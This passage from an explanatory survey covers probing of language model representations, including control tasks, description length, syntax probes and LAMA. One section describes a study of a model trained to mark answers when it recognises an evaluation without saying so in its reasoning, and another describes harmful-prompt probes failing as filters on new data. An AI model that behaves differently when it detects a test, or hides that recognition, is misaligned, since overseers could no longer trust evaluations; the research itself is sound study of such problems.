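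Control tasks do not measure the probe alone, which is a weakness of the method. In the figures above, the same linear probe scored from 65.2 to 75.7 per cent on random tags, depending on which representations it was given. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a method that was 74.48 per cent accurate on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that difference, the method was the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had shown it to be the most selective.

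Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted them by randomizing whatever might inflate a probe's score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

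### The objection from information theory

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to ask whether a high score means that the representation encodes grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that there is no difference between the two.

They start from the premise that a probe is a tool for measuring how much information a representation R carries about a label T. The standard measure is mutual information,

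I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the representation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English parts of speech in their data, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced this to 0.23.

The next premise is that a probe's average cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The best estimate therefore comes from the best-performing probe, however large it is. On this view, weakening a probe to make it more selective only makes the estimate worse.

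The data-processing inequality, the general theorem behind Alain and Bengio's point that a layer cannot add information, implies that a model's representations cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. They contain just as much if no two sentences ever produce identical vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of distinct vectors mild because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, though they ignore the limited precision of numbers in a computer.

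BERT's representations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. A perfect probe would do equally well on either, so its score would reflect the language rather than BERT. The argument doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, which fits the strong results of random baselines. Representations can still differ in how easily an imperfect probe, trained on limited data, can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and urge researchers to define it properly. A good score thus shows only that the model has put information from the sentence into an accessible form, not that it has created information about grammar.

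Their own experiments, which compared BERT with static embeddings in eleven languages, show how far real probes are from perfect ones. In theory, a vector that reflects both a word and its context must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone. In six of the languages, however, the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with static embeddings. If the theory is right, the probes failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors. For grammatical relations, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by no more than about 12 per cent of the initial uncertainty.

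Pimentel and colleagues also criticize control tasks. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag, so a researcher who maximizes selectivity chooses a probe that is bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang had already granted the main premise. They wrote that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it, but they concluded that researchers should restrict the probe. The two papers differ mainly in what they try to measure. The best probe is the right tool for measuring the total amount of information, but the theorem already gives that answer. Measuring how accessible the information is requires a limit on the probe, and how to choose that limit without being arbitrary is an open problem.

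Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same quantities:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the representation is informative, which makes I(T; R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes KL small. These reasons correspond to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations.

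Zhu and Rudzicz also compare control tasks with control functions, which Pimentel and colleagues had proposed as an alternative. A control function leaves the labels alone and degrades the representation, for example by replacing the vector for a word in context with that word's static embedding. The researcher then measures how much worse the probe does. According to Zhu and Rudzicz, the two methods are nearly equivalent. If both use cross-entropy and the randomization is perfect, their errors in estimating I(T; R) differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

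Neither method fully meets this condition. Perfect randomization requires the control labels to be independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's task each word has the same control label wherever it appears, and the representation normally reveals the word. Replacing a vector with a static embedding also leaves some information about part of speech. The result therefore applies to idealised versions of both methods.

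The experimental evidence that the two methods agree is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by each method, and the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single method had similarly low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But that comparison suggests that all of these criteria often disagree. Belinkov reports that the two methods are almost equivalent both in theory and in practice, which overstates how well they agree in practice.

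### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed a measure of ease of extraction a month before Pimentel and colleagues called for one. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so it takes few bits when the probe is confident and correct, and many when it is confident and wrong.

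The receiver also needs the probe, and the cost of the probe has to count too, or a huge one that had memorized every label would seem to make the labels free. The online code handles this by never sending the probe at all. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, using the same procedure and the same random seed, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t_1, t_2, …, t_S, the total is

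L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their representations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Suppose there are eight labels, each with two possible values. Encoding the first two takes 1 bit each. A probe trained on those two gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, so they take 0.32 bits each. A probe trained on all four then gives each of the last four correct labels a probability of 0.95, so they take 0.07 bits each. The total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.30, or about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. If the first probe had given a probability of only 0.6 and the second still 0.95, the total would be about 3.8 bits. The final probe would be just as good, but the code would be longer because the probe needed more examples to predict the labels well.

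Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large multilayer probe. Each cell in the table below gives the result for real tags, then the result for random tags. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, per cent | Online code length |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

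The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones at the embedding layer, because a word's fixed vector determines its random tag but not always its real one. But the random tags take nearly twice as many bits, since the probe has to learn them word by word.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first context layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two intermediate layers, out of 1,000 in each, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes led to the same conclusions.

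Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10. The accuracy ranking of the two context layers also changed with the random seed. Description length separates trained from random networks more clearly too. For part of speech, accuracy was 97.8 per cent on the trained network and 95.7 per cent on the random one, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

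Description length still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained, so a representation has no single true description length. Description lengths are comparable only for the same set of labels, because more labels take more bits to encode. Within those limits, description length is a better guide than accuracy to how accessible a property is.

### Failure on new data

None of these methods checks whether the labels in the probing data stand for the property the researcher has in mind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates what selectivity shows when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose that all the harmful requests in a dataset are questions and all the harmless ones are commands. A probe that detects questions will be accurate on the real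 labels and inaccurate on random ones, so it will be selective without detecting harm. This mistake will show up only in data that includes harmful commands or harmless questions.

Probes for harmful requests have failed in a similar way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the last token's vector to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, using one collection of each. With a small Gemma 3 model, it was 99.6 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Its accuracy was 29.5 per cent on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, and zero with a different training collection and a larger Gemma model.

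HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so 29.5 per cent is the share that the probe caught and should not be compared with chance accuracy. The probe may still have scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones on average, but with a threshold that was wrong for the new data. Measuring AUROC on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have shown whether the threshold was misplaced or the probe's direction was useless, but each new test set in the study contained only one class. In either case, the probe was a poor filter because it missed most of the harmful prompts.

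To find out what the probe had learned, Wang and colleagues compared it with a Naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. The Naive Bayes classifier's accuracy on prompts from the training collections ranged from 84 to 100 per cent and mostly exceeded 95, so vocabulary alone was enough to tell most of the collections apart.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for the small Gemma model classed only 24.4 per cent of one such set as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 82.7 per cent, which suggests that the probe had responded largely to phrasing. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

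The first of these tests is harsher than it looks. The probe was trained on the original prompts, so many of the altered prompts were probably near-copies of training examples with the opposite label, as in Yen's question-answering data. The HarmBench test, which the probe failed, doesn't have this problem.

The models themselves could recognise harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked the small Gemma model directly whether prompts were safe, it answered correctly for 98.5 per cent of the HarmBench prompts. A probe's failure on new data therefore does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

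Wang and colleagues got similar results with other layers and with a multilayer probe, and concluded that the problem is inherent to probing. But they trained each probe on only two collections, which makes it easy for the probe to learn a difference in style. More varied training data may well help, since Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe, trained on far more prompts, lost only about ten points of F1 between validation and test.

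A probe can fail on new data because it learned the wrong pattern, or because the model represents the new data differently. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied the second possibility with probes that separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. If those probes do worse, a mismatch between training and test data can't be the reason.

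Truthfulness probes did worse on statements that were less like ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on simple statements about subjects like cities and animals, and fell as perplexity rose. Ten models from four families showed the same general pattern. So did a method that uses no trained probe, but asks the model whether a statement is true and uses the probabilities of its answers. Translating the statements also lowered the scores, but without raising perplexity. Negating them caused no loss when a multilayer probe had trained on negated statements. Earlier studies had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, so that failure came from the trained probes and not from the model's representations.

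Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of truth "collapse" under superficial changes to the statements. They measured how well a probe of a certain size, trained on a certain amount of data, separates true statements from false ones. A lower score means that truth has become harder to extract, but the model may still represent it in a less convenient form. Heavy typos may also destroy some of the meaning, so even a perfect reader would do worse.

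### Properties without reliable labels

People can label statements as true or prompts as harmful, but they cannot directly see whether a model has recognised that a prompt is a test. Researchers want to detect this "evaluation awareness" because a model that notices it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. Asking the model afterwards does not solve the problem, since the question itself may lead the model to recognise the test.

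Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create the missing labels. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tested whether ten linear probes built on the original model could predict which answers would contain the sign, based on representations computed before it appeared.

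The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. It reached 0.794 on ordinary user conversations, but on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness it scored 0.512 and 0.527, close to guessing. Four of the probes were mean-difference directions from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a real user and one describing an evaluator. Their medians were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but every prompt in that set begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

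The section sign is an imperfect label. It was moderately associated with prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions, but it had a slight negative association with prompts whose intent had made that model suspicious. A probe that correctly detects suspicion about intent could therefore still score badly here. Moving the probes from the original model to the retrained one may also have reduced their accuracy. The study shows that the ten existing probes are not dependable detectors of evaluation awareness, even in a model that relies on fairly obvious cues. It covers only one model and does not rule out that a good probe could be built.

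The choice of label matters this much because a probe can find only a property that someone has defined beforehand. Belinkov points out that this limits researchers to existing labelled datasets, many of them only in English, and to properties they already expect to matter. A model might organise its representations around a distinction that nobody has labelled, and probing would not reveal it. To reduce this limitation, a 2020 study by Michael, Botha and Tenney, which Belinkov cites, used a probe that sorts representations into clusters that nobody had defined beforehand. Some clusters matched familiar categories, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others matched nothing that datasets usually label. The method still needs a labelled property, because it looks for clusters that help to predict one.

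## Syntax: what probes found about grammar

Linguists often describe a sentence's grammar as a tree. In a dependency parse, one word is the root and every other word attaches to the word that governs it. In "The hungry dog barked", "the" and "hungry" attach to "dog", and "dog" attaches to the root, "barked". A probe that labels single words cannot show whether a model represents the whole tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether ELMo and BERT do. These were the leading language models of the time, and neither had seen a parse tree in pretraining.

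### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning started from the distance between two words, counted in steps along the syntax tree. "Dog" and "barked" are one step apart, and "the" and "barked" are two. These distances determine the tree, because words one step apart are always linked.

The structural probe is a matrix B that turns each representation h into a new vector Bh. The same B has to work for every word in every sentence. The squared distance between two transformed words is

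d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j)) · (B(h_i − h_j))

and training looks for the B that minimises

L(B) = Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_(i,j) |d_T(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d_T(i, j) is the number of steps between words i and j in the correct tree. The absolute-value bars matter. The loss printed in Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the paper, lacks them, and without them one could lower the loss forever by enlarging B.

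Suppose a toy model represents each word as a vector of three numbers, with (1, 0, 5) for "the", (0, 1, 0) for "hungry", (0, 0, 3) for "dog" and (−1, 0, 1) for "barked". The third number has nothing to do with grammar, and training has found a B that drops it and keeps the other two.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, hungry | 2 | 27 | 2 |
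| the, dog | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| the, barked | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| hungry, dog | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| hungry, barked | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| dog, barked | 1 | 5 | 1 |

After B, only the distance between "the" and "barked" is wrong, by 2. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so this sentence contributes 4/16 = 0.25 to the loss.

Researchers turn the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the usual method, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a word not yet connected. Starting from "the", it links "the" to "dog", then "dog" to "hungry" and "barked", which gives the correct tree even though one distance is wrong. With the distances before B, the algorithm would have attached "hungry" to "barked".

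Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. Squared distances can also match a tree exactly. If each link in the tree is a step of length 1, perpendicular to every other link, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. In the example, a third dimension would allow "barked" to move to (0, 0, 1), and all six distances would be right.

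Distances do not show which of two linked words governs the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to make the squared length of a word's transformed vector, Bh, match the word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root. The shallower word of a linked pair is the governor. Neither probe gives the type of link, such as subject or object. The polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), also identifies the type by using the angles between words as well as the distances.

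### Scores for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on hand-parsed newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table gives the percentage of links the probe recovered regardless of direction (the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS), the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and how often the depth probe found the root. The first four rows are baselines.

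| Representation | Links correct, per cent | Distance correlation | Root found, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's embedding layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| A context layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first context layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
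| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Linking each word to the next gets nearly half the links right, so 77 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with random weights is more informative, because it shows that training ELMo's context layer cut the share of wrong links from 40.2 to 23.0 per cent. The trees also occupy only a small part of the representations, which have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Giving B more than 64 or 128 output dimensions brought no further gain.

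Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a more powerful probe would almost certainly recover more links, but they wanted to test the strict hypothesis that a single linear map reproduces every tree distance between words in every sentence. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared their probe with a conventional parser of the same small size. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. So the structural probe's score understates how much of the tree a simple method can extract, partly because the probe is also trained to fit the distances between words that are far apart in the tree.

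### Edge probing and the order of the layers

In edge probing, by contrast, the researcher tells the probe which words are related, and the probe labels the relation. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to test many kinds of linguistic information with one design. In semantic role labelling, for example, the probe receives the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" from the sentence "Mary pushed John" and should label Mary as the one who pushes. The probe, a small neural network, receives only the vectors of the marked words, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from the model's representations.

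Tenney and colleagues probed frozen versions of ELMo, BERT and two other models on eight kinds of task, from parts of speech to coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). They compared each model with its own context-free embeddings. Context helped a lot with syntax but comparatively little with meaning. BERT-large beat ELMo by 2.7 F1 points on average and by 7.4 on one coreference dataset. The probe was given the related words and didn't have to find them, so these are not parsing scores.

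In a second paper, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked where in BERT each kind of information becomes available. They had two measures. For one, the probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights s_ℓ, which sum to 1. The average layer is then

Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

For the other, they trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in F1 from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

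Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ, with ℓ starting at 1

For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5.

Both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software ran roughly these steps in roughly this order, hence the paper's title. The result concerns averages, though people often summarise it as each task "peaking" at its own layer. Syntactic information was fairly concentrated, while the weights for some semantic tasks were spread almost evenly over the network. The two measures also gave different locations. In the 24-layer BERT-large, most of the gains in F1 came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The order is therefore better supported than any claim that a particular layer does the parsing.

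The expected layer also depends on how many easy examples a dataset contains. A probe on layer 0, which has no context, got 89 per cent of part-of-speech tags right. Many names could be classified at layer 1, but harder ones needed later layers. A dataset with more hard cases would give the same task a later expected layer.

Individual sentences can break the order too. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT's early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to "organisation", meaning the sports team, only after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked". A decision about meaning apparently came before a simpler one about the type of name.

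*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the analysis on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, using four tasks. Both models roughly followed the original order, though the most useful layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model. Within part-of-speech tagging, the layers were less neatly specialised than a single best layer for the whole task suggests.

### Nonsense words

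A probe can find the right tree partly from the meanings of words. In "The chef tasted the soup", it can use the fact that chefs taste things and soups get tasted. A good selectivity score does not rule this out, because control tasks test for memorised labels, not clues from meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by using sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which have nonsense words but recognisable grammar.

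They trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on about 1,400 sentences, both in their original form and with made-up words. The 1,361 made-up words looked like English and took regular endings. Each replaced a noun, verb, adjective or adverb of the same grammatical form, so the correct syntax tree didn't change. If the probes relied only on syntax, their scores shouldn't have changed either.

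The scores fell for all three models: BERT, RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and GPT-2 (an OpenAI model that processes text from left to right). A probe trained like a parser lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average. It still scored higher on BERT than on any baseline, and 20.4 points higher than on static word vectors combined with word positions.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by distance correlation. One of their baselines uses only sentence length, predicting the links most common in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53 per cent, from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense sentences. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77 per cent, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

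These probes therefore rely on both syntax and meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, since the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes rather than the models. They argue that judging the models would require training the probes on nonsense sentences too, but they did not have enough invented words to do this. The size of the drop also does not show how much the probes rely on syntax and how much on meaning, because the probes had never seen nonsense words in training, and unfamiliar data alone could account for some of the loss.

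Tokenization may have added to the loss. When a tokenizer split a word, the researchers used the vector of its first fragment, and tokenizers split invented words more often than common ones. BERT uses context from both sides, so its vector for the first fragment can reflect later fragments, such as an "-ed" ending that would mark the word as a verb, while GPT-2's cannot. This may be one reason GPT-2 did so badly.

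Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also point out that the task is simple. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 types of link in their data raises the number to just over a billion. Even a probe that predicted every undirected tree correctly would capture only a small part of what linguists mean by syntax.

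### Distance and depth in larger models

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural and polar probes on BERT-large and two models with 7 billion weights, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on 80,000 artificial ones that varied one difficulty at a time.

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on how close two words were. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", having three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep in the tree were also harder to predict. At a depth of 10, a trained probe did no better than the raw distances between the model's vectors.

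A single extra noun next to the verb could mislead the probe. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to "cat", and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. Errors were more common when both nouns had the same number and the verb form fitted either. Stanford NLP's blog post had shown four sentences in which a probe on BERT-large placed the subject and verb close together despite the nouns between them. Diego-Simón and colleagues found fewer such failures in BERT than in the left-to-right models, but their much larger test shows that the four sentences were not typical of probes in general.

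The distance between linked words affected the probes' accuracy more than the depth of nesting did. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the most deeply nested subject and verb, "fox protects", are next to each other, and the probes did best on such pairs. One likely cause is the training data, in which most links join neighbouring words, so a probe that links neighbours is usually right. The models themselves may also represent long-distance links poorly, or in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

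The predictability of the words made little difference. This is consistent with the nonsense-word results because an unexpected word, unlike an invented one, still has a meaning that a probe can use.

### Grammaticality and probability

A probe can also classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, rather than recover their trees. Without a probe, researchers usually test a model's grasp of grammaticality by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences. But a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, yet it may well be more probable than a correct sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole.

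Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compared the two methods on six OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained a logistic regression on the last token's vector to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on three English benchmarks with subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself". They chose the layer and the regularization penalty using held-out damaged sentences, not the benchmarks.

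For the comparison, they used each sentence's average log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length. The table gives the range over the six models, including the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, all sentences together (AUROC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
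| CoLA, single sentences (AUROC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences (AUROC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The first two rows use the same sentences. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, so comparing the sentences within a pair cancels out most influences on probability other than grammar. Sentence probability does fairly well on these comparisons but poorly when the sentences are unrelated, which is where the probe has its largest advantage.

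Within pairs, probability was still more accurate than the probe on some kinds of error. For pronouns like "themselves" that must match an earlier noun, its accuracy was 98 or 99 per cent in every model, while the probe's ranged from 90 to 98 per cent. Probability was also more accurate on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in. The probe was much better on words like "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation, with 80 to 91 per cent accuracy compared with 67 to 72 per cent for probability.

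To check whether the probe was responding to meaning, Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was implausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Sentence probability was substantially better than the probe at identifying the plausible sentence. On the grammar benchmarks, the two scores were only weakly to moderately correlated, with rank correlations from 0.09 to 0.47. Giving the probe the sentence's probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance.

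The probe also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. For the larger Gemma model, its AUROC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for probability. On Russian, the probe scored 0.58 to 0.65 across the four models tested, while probability scored 0.44 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In Dutch, however, probability was better than the probe at choosing within pairs for all four models.

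The probe had one advantage in this comparison, since it was trained on up to 80,000 labelled sentences and the probability score involved no such training. But a probe can learn little about reflexive pronouns or negation from random insertions and shuffles, so its success on those errors probably depends on distinctions already present in the representations. These distinctions are far from sharp, however, as the probe for OLMo-3-7B had an AUROC of at most 0.60 on SyntaxGym, not much better than guessing.

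### Subject, verb and object probes built from a theory

Wang and colleagues' probe gives one score for a whole sentence, while the filler-role theory in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* covers which word plays which role. The theory binds each word (the filler, in this case) to its role by multiplying the word's vector by a vector for the role. Without this step, the word vectors in "the chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" would add up to the same vector.

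As a toy example, let "chef" be 2 and "actor" 5, and let the roles be (1, 0) for subject and (1, 1) for object. The first sentence becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5), and the second becomes (7, 2). The vector (1, −1) recovers the subject because its dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. It gives 7 − 5 = 2 ("chef") for the first sentence and 7 − 2 = 5 ("actor") for the second. This step, called unbinding in the theory, is a weighted sum, so it is also a linear probe.

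Zhang Enyan and R. Thomas McCoy applied this to 29,645 sentences of the form "the chef will see the actor", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They first fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a linear map W so that the vectors, combined and passed through W, approximated a frozen model's representation of each sentence. To build a probe without further training, they approximately inverted W, unbound the role they wanted, and compared the result with the vectors for the possible words.

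On EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces one vector per text, both the constructed probes and linear probes trained in the usual way identified the subject, verb and object with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. On ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, the constructed probes were 89.6 per cent accurate for subjects and 91.5 per cent for objects, while the trained probes were 99.3 and 96.5 per cent accurate. Guessing would be right about 1.3 per cent of the time.

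The constructed subject and object probes share one set of word vectors, so their success suggests that the models represent "chef" in much the same way whether it is the subject or the object. Two probes trained separately could not show this. The constructed probes still need labelled data, because fitting the filler and role vectors requires knowing each sentence's subject, verb and object.

The subject is always the second word in these sentences and the object always the last, so a model that recorded only word positions would give the same results. Questions such as "Which chef will the actor see?", where the object comes first, would separate grammatical role from position.

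## Common-sense knowledge: what the representations hold and what the outputs show

Recognizing that a grammatical sentence describes something absurd takes common sense, such as knowing that ice cools a drink and fire doesn't. The best-known early evidence that language models have such knowledge came from prompts, not from classifiers trained on representations.

### LAMA and the wording of questions

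*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a collection of statements with one word missing, such as "Ravens can ___". The common-sense statements come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and the rest mostly concern people, places and products. A frozen model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for each blank, and an answer was correct only if the expected word came first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The baseline always gives the most common answer for that type of fact.

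| Source of the statements | Number | Baseline | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| T-REx (41 kinds of fact) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 7.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD (reworded quiz questions) | 305 | – | 4.3 | 17.4 |

On T-REx, BERT-large scored close to the 33.8 per cent achieved by a conventional system that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences known to state them. On ConceptNet, it was right four times as often as the baseline but still filled four blanks in five incorrectly.

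Many of these misses are consistent with common sense. For "A pond is for ___", BERT-large answered "swimming" where the answer key had "fish", and for "Birds have ___" it answered "wings" instead of "feathers". Of the ten randomly chosen ConceptNet statements that Petroni and colleagues list, BERT-large got only one right by the official rule, but nearly all its other answers made sensible sentences.

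The wording of the prompt also affects a model's answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, found that BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but correctly completed "DirectX is created by ___" with "Microsoft". They gathered alternative wordings by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention the subject and object of a known fact, and by translating prompts into German and back. Using the best single wording for each kind of fact raised accuracy on T-REx from 32.3 to 39.4 per cent for BERT-large, and from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent for the smaller BERT-base. Combining several wordings raised BERT-base's accuracy further, to 39.6 per cent.

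A wrong answer to one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, which is why Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound. But Jiang and colleagues chose their prompt wordings using several hundred known facts of each kind. Choosing prompts this way requires labelled examples, as training a probe does, so prompting loses one of its advantages over probing.

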